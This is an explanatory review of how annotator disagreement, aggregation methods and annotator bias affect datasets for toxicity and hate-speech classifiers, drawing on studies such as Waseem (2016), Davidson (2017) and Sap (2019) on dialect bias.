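# Small Consensus-Labeled Datasets and Large Crowd-Labeled Datasets for Value Judgments

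## How labels carry value judgments, and the three reasons annotators differ

Many AI systems have to make judgments on which people's standards differ, such as whether a comment is toxic, whether an advertisement is unsafe, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Developers mostly teach these judgments by asking people, called annotators, to label examples, then training a model to reproduce the labels. A labeling task is value-laden when the answer depends partly on what people think is right, harmful or acceptable. A model trained on such a task also learns the annotators' values, or the values in their instructions.

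Developers can buy broadly two kinds of label. A crowd label comes from a single annotator with little training, usually hired online, and is cheap enough that a dataset can contain many thousands. A consensus label is one that several annotators support. It costs more because several people must label the same item and someone may have to settle their differences, so consensus datasets tend to be small, sometimes a few hundred items. Whether the small dataset or the large one trains the better model depends a good deal on why annotators disagree.

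### One comment and five annotators

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected English tweets from 2020 about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter, and had five American crowd annotators mark each as offensive or not. One tweet, slightly reworded, reads "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter". Three annotators marked it offensive and two did not.

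One of them may have pressed the wrong button. Slips like this, from haste or tiredness, are random label error. Each annotator makes them independently, so they cancel out as labels accumulate. Or the three who chose "offensive" may have skimmed, seen a swear word beside the name of a political movement, and taken the tweet for an insult. Making the same mistake for the same reason is systematic label error, and more annotators who read the same way would only repeat it. Or all five may have read carefully and understood that the writer was pleased, but differed over whether swearing in public is offensive. This is genuine disagreement, in which careful annotators give different labels because they hold different values or have different experience.

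The vote is three to two in every case, so a developer who sees only the votes cannot tell which of these happened. Such splits are common. Of the 10,753 tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues labeled, about 43% drew a unanimous vote, 29% split four to one and 28% split three to two. They had picked many of the tweets for being hard, and they estimate that about 12% of their full pool of 400,000 would split three to two. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) used broader questions, including whether a participant would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform, and found some disagreement on 85% of comments.

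### Measuring agreement

Raw percentages flatter annotators when one label is rare. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two annotators for chance:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two annotators each mark 10% of comments as toxic and agree on 90% of comments, then by chance both would choose "toxic" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the comments and "not toxic" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or only about 0.44. Out of 100 comments, at least one annotator marked 15 as toxic, and both marked 5 of those as toxic.

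The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be wider in practice. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), 20 annotators were asked whether they personally felt that each of 200 Twitter posts was hateful. Average agreement was 73.9%, but Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was 0.20. A low kappa can come from carelessness, poor instructions or a real difference in values. A high kappa doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct, since two annotators who share a misreading will agree on wrong labels.

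### Finding the cause of a split vote

Several groups have tried to sort disagreements by cause. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), a trained linguist assigned a main cause of disagreement to each of 2,574 tweets with split votes. The cause was subjectivity for 1,699 of them, about two thirds, and these mostly involved swearing or divisive politics ("2nd wave about to be a bitch" is one example). Another 503 were ambiguous, for instance because of sarcasm or metaphor, and 360 lacked information, such as who "them" referred to. Carelessness seemed to be the main cause for only 12.

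That last figure is surely too low for an ordinary crowd, because the original researchers had removed annotators who failed control questions. The linguist also inferred the causes from the tweets, without speaking to the annotators. A second linguist repeated the exercise on 200 tweets and reached a kappa of 0.59 with the first. Ambiguity does not fit neatly under any of the three sources. An annotator who cannot tell whether a remark is sarcastic has to guess, and the guesses may scatter, like random error, or all lean towards the literal reading, like systematic error.

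Researchers can avoid guessing why annotators differ by asking them. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, explain their labels and then recheck them. It counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) did something similar with Reddit comments. Three expert annotators reviewed their own conflicting answers about what 47 English comments implied, for instance whom a comment targeted. Depending on the question, error explained the conflict in 2% to 21% of comments. In up to 34%, the annotators had chosen different answers that they all accepted as correct, and in up to 19% they saw the comment differently. The sample is small and excludes disputes over toxicity itself, because it contains only comments that all three had already agreed were toxic or not toxic.

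In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) compared the words that annotators highlighted in HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts. Three annotators labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that decided their label. On posts where the annotators split between hate speech and offensive, 73% of the pairs who chose different labels had at least 30% of their highlighted words in common, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. To the researchers, this suggests that annotators had different thresholds for hate, not that they read carelessly. The overlap is decent evidence against inattention but weaker evidence against misreading, since two people can both highlight a swear word when one of them has missed the joke. The researchers also accept that with three annotators, a two-to-one vote may still be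 one person's mistake.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowd annotators label the same 50 contested tweets twice, two weeks apart. Any two annotators agreed on 68.3% of tweets on average, but annotators repeated their own earlier label on only 74.4%. Two people with identical views who were this inconsistent would disagree on about 26% of tweets, compared with the 32% observed between annotators. This suggests that much of what looks like disagreement over values is people wavering over hard cases.

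Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to identify real differences in perspective by looking for items where annotators disagreed with each other but were consistent with themselves. But when two researchers independently sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their labels did not match the measurements, and their agreement with each other on the tweets was low (a kappa of 0.26). The study had only sixteen annotators, and a larger one might do better. For now, any figure for how much of a dataset's disagreement reflects real differences in perspective is a rough estimate.

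### Four routes to one label

Developers turn differing labels into one by majority vote, filtering for agreement, adjudication or deliberation. Papers often call the result "consensus" regardless of the method. The Black Lives Matter tweet could get a different label, or be dropped from the dataset, depending on which method is used.

Under majority vote, annotators label each item alone and it takes the label most of them chose, so the tweet becomes "offensive". Voting is cheap and removes independent mistakes, but a three-to-two split produces the same label as a unanimous verdict, and the data doesn't record that two people saw nothing wrong. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), a paper on OpenAI's moderation system, acknowledges that disagreement over data from or about marginalized groups may itself be informative, and that a majority vote can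 limit how much minority perspectives appear.

Filtering for agreement means discarding items, or individual labels, on which annotators differ. Leonardelli and colleagues measured how this affects an offensive-tweet classifier based on BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. They scored it by F1, which combines missed offensive tweets and false alarms into one figure with a maximum of 1. Training on 900 unanimous tweets gave 0.746. Adding 1,800 tweets, half split four to one and half split three to two, did not improve the score, which was 0.745.

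The contested labels carried information. When the researchers trained only on tweets with three-to-two votes, replacing the majority labels with coin flips lowered F1 from 0.639 to 0.505. Removing contested tweets also changes the proportion of offensive ones. By majority vote, 31% of all the tweets were offensive, but only about 19% of the unanimous ones were, because people agree more readily that something is harmless. The researchers rebalanced their training sets to correct for this. A developer who simply deleted the contested items would end up with a dataset short of offensive examples, especially borderline ones.

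In adjudication, one or more experts decide the final label. The tweet's label then depends on who the experts are and which rule they apply. Adjudication can correct a mistake that the whole crowd shares, which voting cannot do, but it can also replace the judgment of five people with one expert's preferences.

In deliberation, annotators exchange reasons and may then change their labels. If somebody points out that the writer is cheering, the three who objected might change their minds, or they might still object to the swearing. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes a procedure that combines two of the routes. Annotators first labeled alone, and a majority vote gave a provisional answer. Each annotator then reviewed the results and flagged any they disputed, and the group discussed the flagged samples together with those on which everyone had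 differed. They usually reached agreement, and recorded "No consensus" when they could not. They used a separate label, "Cannot say", when everyone agreed that the toxicity could not be determined. Discussion can supply facts that some annotators lacked, but it also ends their independence, so five people who agree after talking are weaker evidence than five who agree independently.

### What more labels can repair

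The argument for using many annotators depends on their errors being independent. It dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet applied it to juries. Suppose a comment has one correct label and each annotator independently finds it 70% of the time. With five annotators, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are, which has probability 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 84%. With 11 annotators, the majority is right about 92% of the time. Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, show that the chance of a wrong majority shrinks exponentially as annotators are added, provided they err independently and are wrong less than half the time on average.

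By the same arithmetic, adding annotators makes a majority vote less accurate when each annotator is less than 50% likely to be right. If a shared misreading leaves each annotator with a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of five annotators is right about 32% of the time, a vote of 11 about 25%, and a vote of 101 about 2%.

Real datasets contain both kinds of item, and average accuracy hides the difference. A crowd might be right 80% of the time on three quarters of the comments and 40% of the time on the rest, where irony or dialect misleads most readers. Its average accuracy is 70%, but a majority vote of 11 annotators gets only about 80% of labels right, compared with 92% if accuracy were 70% on every comment. Adding more annotators lowers the figure towards 75%, because the misleading comments almost all end up with the wrong label.

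Random error does less damage than one might expect even when nobody votes and the model trains on single labels. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird worked out the theory in 1988, and Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the proof. Let each label be wrong with probability e, and let a model have a true error rate R. The model disagrees with a label when the label is right and the model wrong, with probability (1 − e)R, or when the label is wrong and the model right, with probability e(1 − R). Together these come to

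e + R(1 − 2e)

At e = 0.3, a model with a true error rate of 10% disagrees with 34% of the labels, and a model with a true error rate of 20% disagrees with 38%. The better model still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 4, which is a factor of 1 − 2e. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so as a rule of thumb, n labels with random error rate e are worth about n(1 − 2e)² clean ones. A lower bound in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) contains the same factor and holds even for learners that run on quantum computers, so a better algorithm cannot avoid it.

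The rule assumes that there are two possible labels and that each item's label flips independently, with the same probability below one half. It also assumes that the learner picks the model that disagrees least with the labels, from a set of models that is not too large for the amount of data. A big neural network that trains for too long can break this last condition by memorizing individual wrong labels. Diochnos also covers a more realistic version, in which some items are harder to label and have higher error rates, but the rate must still be below one half on every item. Neither version covers a shared misreading that fools most annotators.

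Under those conditions, 100,000 labels are worth about 64,000 clean ones at e = 0.1, 16,000 at e = 0.3, and 4,000 at e = 0.4. A comparison from ad safety at Google set a few hundred expert labels against 100,000 crowd labels. For random error to reduce the value of 100,000 labels to that of 400, annotators would have to be wrong about 47% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Random error alone therefore cannot explain a few hundred expert labels outperforming 100,000 crowd labels. The crowd could have shared a misreading or labeled by a different standard from the one in the test.

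Heinecke and Reyzin compared the theoretical cost of training on one label per item with the cost of first buying enough votes to make every item's label reliable. Voting on every item cost slightly more for the same final accuracy. So if error is random, a developer has no reason to pay for consensus on every item, and any advantage of consensus labels must have another source.

### Soft labels

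A developer can also train a model on soft labels, which give the share of annotators who chose each answer, instead of on a single answer. The tweet gets 0.6 for "offensive" and 0.4 for "not offensive". For HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues write two votes for hate speech and one for offensive as [0.67, 0, 0.33], where the middle number is the share for "normal". Google's Perspective API, a widely used service that scores comments for toxicity, also trains on such shares. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) gives the example of a text that receives 0.3 because 3 of 10 annotators find it toxic.

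In training, the model outputs a probability q that the tweet is offensive, and the penalty is −[0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q)], which is smallest at q = 0.6. A majority label would remove the term for the two dissenters, so training would push q towards 1.

Soft labels need more annotators than most datasets have. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) points out that one vote among three annotators gives a comment a score of 0.33, which makes it look more offensive than a comment that 100 out of 1,000 people find offensive, which scores 0.10. Soft labels also don't distinguish mistakes from real disagreement. If everyone considered a comment offensive but 10% of the labels were mistakes, the soft label would be about 0.9 and wrongly suggest that some annotators disagreed.

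Soft labels also don't reliably raise accuracy. In the HateXplain experiment, the model trained on soft labels and the one trained on majority labels both scored 69.1%. The soft-label model was somewhat less confident when it got a borderline post wrong (0.65 on average, compared with 0.71), which helps if a person reviews the uncertain cases. But a platform must eventually remove a comment or leave it up, and it then has to treat a probability of 0.6 as a yes. *Jury Learning* (2022) argues more generally that a model can reproduce the majority's view even when the developer has kept every individual label, because training rewards accurate predictions of the largest group's opinion.

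### A policy, a typical view or a spread of views

Whether the two dissenters on the tweet made a mistake depends on what the label is supposed to record. It could record how a written policy classifies the tweet. OffensEval, a public competition in detecting offensive tweets, counted profanity as offensive, and Leonardelli and colleagues had to add that rule to their own instructions before they relabeled some of OffensEval's data. Under that rule, "I love this shit!" is offensive and the two dissenters are wrong, regardless of how they feel about swearing.

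A second target is the typical person's view, meaning what most members of some population would say. A majority vote suits this target in principle, but five people are a small sample. If 60% of the population found the tweet offensive, a fresh panel of five would return the opposite majority nearly a third of the time. The developer also has to specify the population, and the people who happened to be online that day are seldom the right one. The third target is the spread of views. Here the 60–40 split is itself the correct label, so soft labels are the natural format. This target is the most expensive of the three. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, and they cite one study that used 641 annotators to cover 15 examples.

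Röttger and colleagues call labeling to a policy prescriptive and labeling by personal belief descriptive. In their experiment, the 20 annotators who gave their personal view reached a kappa of 0.20. A second group of 20 labeled the same posts under detailed guidelines and reached 93.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.78. A third group received only a short definition of hate speech and agreed no better than the first, at 72.5% and 0.15. Evidently people given only a definition still apply their own views, and it takes detailed guidelines to prevent this. The second group agreed about what the guidelines required. Whoever wrote the guidelines had made the value judgment for them, and outsiders can read the guidelines and object.

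Whether a disagreement counts as error depends on what the labels are meant to capture. If they are meant to apply a policy, an annotator who follows personal conviction against the rules adds error, and the error is systematic if many annotators share that conviction. If the labels are meant to record the spread of views, the same label is correct and shouldn't be overruled. A dataset whose builders never chose between these purposes is hard to use for either. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical check on whether a finished set of labels behaves as if there were one shared truth or several individual ones, and suggests aggregating the labels only in the first case.

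### Whose labels form the test set

The same choice arises when someone compares two training sets, because the test items need labels too. Suppose experts and crowd annotators apply standards that differ on 10% of comments. A model that has learned the crowd's standard perfectly will score 90% on a test that experts labeled. A model that learned from a few hundred expert labels and still makes 8% errors by the experts' standard will score 92%. If the crowd labels the same test instead, the first model scores 100% and the second at most 98%. An experiment that trains and tests on expert labels therefore measures the combined effect of the training labels' quality and their match with the standard used to label the test.

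The choice of test items also affects a classifier's score. The BERT classifier that Leonardelli and colleagues trained on unanimous tweets reached an F1 of 0.847 on other unanimous tweets and 0.552 on tweets whose annotators split three to two. When they relabeled a sample of OffensEval's test data, about three quarters of it was unanimous and only a tenth split three to two. The competition's systems averaged 0.915 on the unanimous tweets and 0.656 on the three-to-two tweets, so their overall scores were high largely because the test data had few hard cases. Filtering a test set for agreement will raise scores in the same way.

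In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared predictions with each annotator's stable opinion instead of the usual single combined label. To separate stable opinions from passing slips, they first estimated how often annotators contradict themselves. They measured performance with ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a well-known toxicity dataset, models had scored 0.95 against the combined labels. Gordon and colleagues found that even a hypothetical classifier that reproduced every combined label would score only 0.73 against the individual opinions. For tasks such as recognizing objects in photographs, the same correction changed the scores very little.

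## Hate speech on Twitter: activists and crowd workers label the same posts

Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, had two groups label the same 6,909 tweets for hate speech. The experts were feminist and anti-racism activists. Waseem recruited the crowd workers without selection from CrowdFlower, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Both groups labeled each tweet "racism", "sexism", "both" or "neither".

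The crowd found far more hate speech than the activists, who might have been expected to be the more sensitive group. The crowd's majority vote marked 5.80% of the tweets as racist and 19.00% as sexist, compared with 1.41% and 13.08% for the activists. Including tweets marked "both", the crowd labeled about 504 tweets as racist and the activists about 146, so the activists must have disagreed with at least 70% of the crowd's racism labels.

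### Agreement within the crowd and with the experts

Crowd annotators agreed with one another moderately well (kappa = 0.57), but their majority vote agreed less well with the activists (0.34). If the crowd had applied the activists' standard and made independent mistakes, its majority vote should have agreed with a consistent expert better than two crowd members agreed with each other. The figures fit better with a crowd that shared a different standard or a common misreading, which the majority vote preserved.

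That inference assumes that the activists labeled consistently, which Waseem's data cannot confirm. To protect their privacy, Waseem treated them as a single annotator, so the paper doesn't report how much they agreed with each other. Substantial disagreement among them would also lower the kappa. The activists also worked from a written list of tests for hate speech, and Waseem doesn't say whether the crowd received the same list, so some of the gap could come from the instructions rather than expertise.

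*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), a German study, found the opposite order. Six crowd annotators labeled comments from political parties' TikTok accounts for hostility to immigrants, and a specialist then labeled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The crowd annotators agreed with each other at an average pairwise kappa of 0.47. The specialist agreed with individual crowd annotators at an average kappa of 0.65, and with their majority label at 0.73. Here the crowd annotators seem to have shared the specialist's standard and made mostly independent mistakes in applying it.

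Hakimi and colleagues prepared their crowd much more carefully than Waseem did. They kept six of eight recruits after a qualifying test and asked them separately whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. In a pilot that asked one overall question, Fleiss's kappa was only 0.175. How far a crowd differs from experts evidently depends a good deal on how the developer recruits and questions it.

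### Whether expert labels trained a better classifier

Waseem also trained classifiers on each group's labels and concluded that the expert labels produced better classifiers. With the feature sets the paper calls "best", F1 was 91.19 out of 100 for expert labels and 83.88 for crowd labels. These classifiers used simple features such as word counts, and their scores are only of historical interest. The comparison also has problems that would matter just as much with a modern model.

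The main one is that Waseem tested each classifier on its own group's labels. The 91.19 measures how well one classifier predicted the activists' labels, and the 83.88 measures how well another predicted the crowd's. A group's labels can be easy to predict because they are good, or because the group almost always gives the same answer.

The activists did mostly give the same answer, and this explains nearly all of the gap. Suppose a share p of the tweets carries the label "neither", and a classifier chooses "neither" every time. Its precision on that label is p and its recall is 1, so its F1 there is 2p/(1 + p). Its F1 on every other label is 0. Weighting each label by its frequency gives an overall score of

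2p² / (1 + p)

For p = 0.848 this comes to 0.778, and for p = 0.798 it comes to 0.708. Waseem's baseline scores are 77.77 for the experts and 70.84 for the crowd, with recalls of 84.76% and 79.80%, so the baseline appears to be exactly this kind of classifier. (The implied share of "neither" for the crowd is higher than the 71.94% that the paper reports elsewhere, and Waseem doesn't explain the difference.)

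| Features | F1 on expert labels | F1 on crowd labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.77 | 70.84 | 6.93 |
| Mainly words and short character sequences | 91.24 | 86.39 | 4.85 |
| "Best" set for each group | 91.19 | 83.88 | 7.31 |

A classifier that had learned nothing would thus have scored almost 7 points higher on the expert labels than on the crowd labels. With the features based on words and characters, the gap was smaller. The expert labels may still have been somewhat easier to learn, though that would not necessarily make them more correct. Using the "best" sets, the expert classifier covered 60% of the distance between its baseline and a perfect score, and the crowd classifier covered 45%.

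The activists may also have benefited from being able to skip tweets they weren't confident about, whereas the crowd workers had to label every tweet they saw. Waseem left the skipped tweets out of the crowd's task, so both groups labeled the same tweets, but only those an activist had felt confident about.

A classifier could also get a high F1 while failing on the labels that mattered most. The activists marked only about 97 tweets as racist and not sexist, so a classifier could miss all of them and lose little more than a point of F1. Waseem found that several features scored well without identifying a single example of the rarer labels. One of these was counts of single words, which had the highest F1 of any feature on the crowd labels. Waseem warned that F1 might be the wrong measure for such data.

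In the only outside test, Waseem ran the best system on an earlier dataset that Waseem and Dirk Hovy had labeled. It matched the earlier classifier at separating hate speech from other tweets (an F1 of 70.05 against 69.94) but did much worse at telling racism from sexism (53.43 against 73.89). The paper gives no separate results for the two groups' labels on this test. The dataset is also a poor test of a classifier. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) note in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that two users wrote 70% of its sexist tweets and one user wrote 99% of its racist ones, so a classifier could do well by recognizing how those people write.

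A fairer experiment would score both classifiers against the same labels. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) did this with group members and outsiders in place of activists and crowd workers. It used machine-generated posts about eight groups, including Muslims and women. Three members of the group in question and three outsiders labeled each post. Group members are not experts in Waseem's sense, but like the activists they may recognize things that outsiders miss. The group members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and the outsiders called posts toxic more often, as Waseem's crowd had.

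Suvarna and colleagues then fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on the members' labels, the outsiders' labels or a majority vote of both, and tested each version against the members' labels. Accuracy rose from 64.3% before fine-tuning to 75.2% with the members' labels, 74.9% with the majority vote and 72.3% with the outsiders' labels. Fine-tuning therefore added at least 8 points whichever labels were used, and the choice of annotators changed the result by at most 3. On the 669 test posts, the version trained on the members' labels got about two more posts right than the majority-vote version and about 19 more than the version trained on the outsiders' labels. Some of the 19-post gap could be chance, and the test used the members' own standard.

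### Sending experts only the split votes

Waseem's more useful result may be a cheaper way to use experts. On tweets where the crowd was unanimous, its agreement with the activists rose from a kappa of 0.34 to 0.70. Waseem therefore proposed accepting unanimous crowd labels and having experts label mainly the tweets on which the crowd split.

The paper doesn't report how many tweets drew a unanimous vote, so we don't know how much expert work this would save, but the German data gives some idea. Hakimi and colleagues' specialist agreed with the crowd on 96.3% of the unanimous comments and 71.8% of the others. These percentages imply that about 81 of the 120 comments were unanimous, and that the specialist disagreed with the majority on 3 of those and 11 of the 39 split ones. A developer who sent only the split comments to the specialist would have cut the expert's work by about two thirds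 and still corrected 11 of the 14 labels that the specialist would have changed. This is a good result, but it comes from one specialist and a small sample.

The three remaining labels are the weakness of the scheme. When the whole crowd makes the same mistake, the vote is unanimous, so the experts never see the mistake. How often this happens depends on the material and the crowd, and the large Twitter datasets of the following years suggest that such mistakes can be common.

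### Two large crowd-labeled datasets

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, wanted to separate hate speech from other offensive language. They started from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They searched Twitter for these terms and found 33,458 users, whose timelines contained 85.4 million tweets. From these they randomly sampled 25,000 tweets containing a listed term. At least three CrowdFlower annotators labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The instructions said that an offensive word did not in itself make a tweet hate speech. The researchers dropped tweets without a majority label, which left 24,802.

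By majority vote, annotators labeled 76% of the tweets offensive and only 5% hate speech. They unanimously labeled just 1.3% hate speech. A classifier trained on these labels reached an overall F1 of 0.90 but, like Waseem's, performed poorly on the rare label. Only 44% of the tweets it flagged as hate speech carried that label, and it missed 39% of the tweets that did. Some of the labels were plainly wrong. In one tweet that the crowd had marked as hate speech, the writer asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" name of the Washington Redskins football team. Davidson and colleagues suspected that annotators had skimmed it and reacted to the slur.

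Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, mostly avoided choosing tweets by keyword, which skews a dataset towards those keywords. They collected 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017 and sampled at random. But annotators found only about 4% of a random sample to be abusive or hateful, so the researchers drew an eighth of the final dataset from tweets with strongly negative wording and at least one word from a list of offensive terms.

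Founta and colleagues also tested the labels before paying for the full dataset. In early rounds, annotators could call a tweet offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam or normal. When 10 to 20 people labeled each of 88 inappropriate tweets, they seldom agreed on the type. The researchers then merged "offensive" and "aggressive" into "abusive" and dropped "cyberbullying", which few people had used. Agreement rose sharply with the four remaining labels. At least four of five annotators agreed on almost 70% of the trial tweets and on about 56% of the 80,000 tweets in the final round. Part of this agreement comes from no longer asking people to make distinctions they had disagreed about.

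Later papers usually give the dataset's size as 100,000 tweets. The version described in *Restricted Dataset for "Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior"* (2020) has about that many rows, but about 8,000 of them repeat the text of another row because of retweets.

Every tweet was in English, but 48% of the annotators came from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States. Researchers can't assume that such a crowd will recognize how particular American communities use certain words.

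### African American English

African American English is a dialect spoken by many African Americans and some other people. Some words that sound insulting elsewhere are harmless in it. Sap and colleagues give the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which just means "I saw him yesterday". Google's Perspective API rated the first sentence 95% likely to be toxic and the second 6%.

To check whether the large datasets contained the same mistake, Sap and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in the dialect. In the Davidson data, this probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It had almost no correlation with "hate speech" (−0.06), so the problem in that dataset was mainly with the milder label. In the Founta data, the correlation was 0.35 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful".

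These correlations don't by themselves prove that the annotators were wrong. Davidson and colleagues chose tweets that contained words from a list, which would tend to select tweets in the dialect that contain such words. Founta and colleagues defined abusive language broadly enough to include rude language with profanity that shows "intense emotion", so an annotator could have marked some friendly swearing as abusive by following the definition. Sap and colleagues assume that tweets in one dialect are on average no more toxic than tweets in another, but acknowledge that testing this would take a deep understanding of the norms of profane speech. They also checked whether one or two common words explained the correlations. When they removed all the tweets containing any given word, nearly all the correlations held up. The exception was "hateful" in the Founta data, where the correlation fell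 to 0.05 without two forms of one reclaimed slur.

The classifiers added further errors, even when judged by the crowd's own labels. Sap and colleagues trained one on each dataset and looked at tweets that the crowd had not found offensive. The classifier trained on the Davidson data wrongly called 46.3% of these tweets offensive when they were in African American English, and 9.0% when they were in English associated with white speakers. For the Founta data and the label "abusive", the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. If most tweets in a dialect are labeled "offensive", the dialect's ordinary words become good predictors of that label, and the classifier applies it to harmless tweets too.

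Accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem. The Davidson classifier correctly labeled 94.3% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the others, so it seemed to handle the dialect better. Its accuracy was high because so many of those tweets were also labeled "offensive" in the test data. On a separate collection, in which users had reported their own race, it was about 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive when the author was African American.

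Sap and colleagues then tested whether annotators would label tweets differently if they knew about the dialect. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and recruited three separate groups on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another marketplace for online tasks. One group saw only the tweet, another saw the tweet and its estimated dialect, and the third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. The last two groups also read a note explaining that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them.

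For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the first group's answers were that the tweet could offend somebody, compared with 33.1% among people who saw the dialect and 30.1% among those who saw the likely race. When asked whether the tweet offended them personally, 26.9% of the first group said yes, compared with 23.2% of those who saw the dialect and 18.0% of those who saw the likely race. On this second question, only the effect of showing the likely race was statistically significant.

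The experiment has some weaknesses. About three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The note also nearly gave them the answer, so part of the drop could be obedience. Still, the drop suggests that many of the original labels reflected a lack of information that a few lines of explanation can supply. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels, so we don't know how much the explanation would have helped one.

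More labels of the same kind would not have supplied that information. The Founta dataset is several times the size of the Davidson dataset and has more annotators per tweet, yet it shows a similar association. Waseem's scheme would not have caught much of it either, because no expert would have looked at the 53% of Davidson tweets that annotators unanimously labeled "offensive".

The same kind of error appears in newer systems. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training. The models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American English than on texts in mainstream white English, and they often scored the mainstream version higher.

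Developers can also get cheap labels from language models instead of a crowd. Hakimi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 label about 25,000 comments for $28, whereas 3,800 crowd labels cost $316. Classifiers trained on the larger set did better for three of the four base models when tested against the crowd's majority labels. For one of these, F1 rose from 0.726 to 0.771. But on comments about border control, GPT-5.2 and a second language model labeled comments as hostile 45 to 63 percentage points more often than people did, depending on the setup. Labeling more comments with the same models would repeat this error, which barely affected the overall score because few comments concerned border control.

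### Bias among experts

Experts have their own biases and disagree with one another. Waseem's dataset shared 2,876 tweets with the earlier Waseem and Hovy dataset, and on these the new annotators, including the activists, agreed with the earlier labels at an average kappa of only 0.14. In most of the disagreements, Waseem and Hovy had labeled a tweet as hate speech and the new annotators had not. Waseem thought personal bias might explain this, since the two researchers had labeled the earlier data themselves and an outsider had reviewed only the tweets they marked as hateful.

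*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) looked for bias in a dataset of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. At least three of 18 trained annotators labeled each post. The annotators were psychology research assistants who had studied a manual and passed a test. To measure stereotypes, the researchers calculated how closely each social group's name is associated with words for competence and warmth in Wikipedia articles. Annotators disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as less competent or less warm. They were also more likely to label a post as hate speech if it mentioned a group stereotyped as less competent.

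Untrained annotators showed a different pattern in a separate study of 857 American adults. They gave more hate speech labels to posts about groups they personally considered competent, by about 3% for each point on an eight-point scale. Training may have changed which groups annotators were most alert to protecting, but the two studies are hard to compare because they used different posts and measured stereotypes differently. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues note that the trained annotators' pattern might not be bias, because people on Gab may have attacked some groups more often. They also point out that the trained annotators were mostly young, educated and liberal. If people with that background share a blind spot, hiring more of them will not remove it.

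Annotators' politics also affects how often they agree with experts. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) studied misogynistic tweets sent to public figures. Two of the researchers labeled the tweets independently, and a third, a specialist in anti-discrimination and media law, settled their disagreements. They then had 109 crowd annotators judge 140 of the tweets, 50 of which the experts had labeled hateful. When the only choices were hate speech or not, left-leaning annotators agreed with the experts 70.3% of the time, right-leaning annotators 62.6% and centrists 57.5%. An annotator who never marked anything as hate speech would have agreed about 64% of the time.

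Right-leaning annotators marked more tweets as hate speech than left-leaning ones (41.5% against 28.9%), so they were not simply more tolerant of abuse. People who scored higher on benevolent sexism, a patronizing attitude that includes the belief that women need men's protection, also agreed less with the experts (a correlation of −0.45). These annotators may have judged the tweets badly or held a different standard from the three experts. We can't tell which from the study, and Hettiachchi and colleagues caution that their expert labels are not ground truth.

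They also interviewed nine other crowd annotators. Several said they put a client's instructions ahead of their own opinions, partly because a client who disliked their labels could refuse to pay. Crowd labels may therefore partly reflect what annotators think the client wants.

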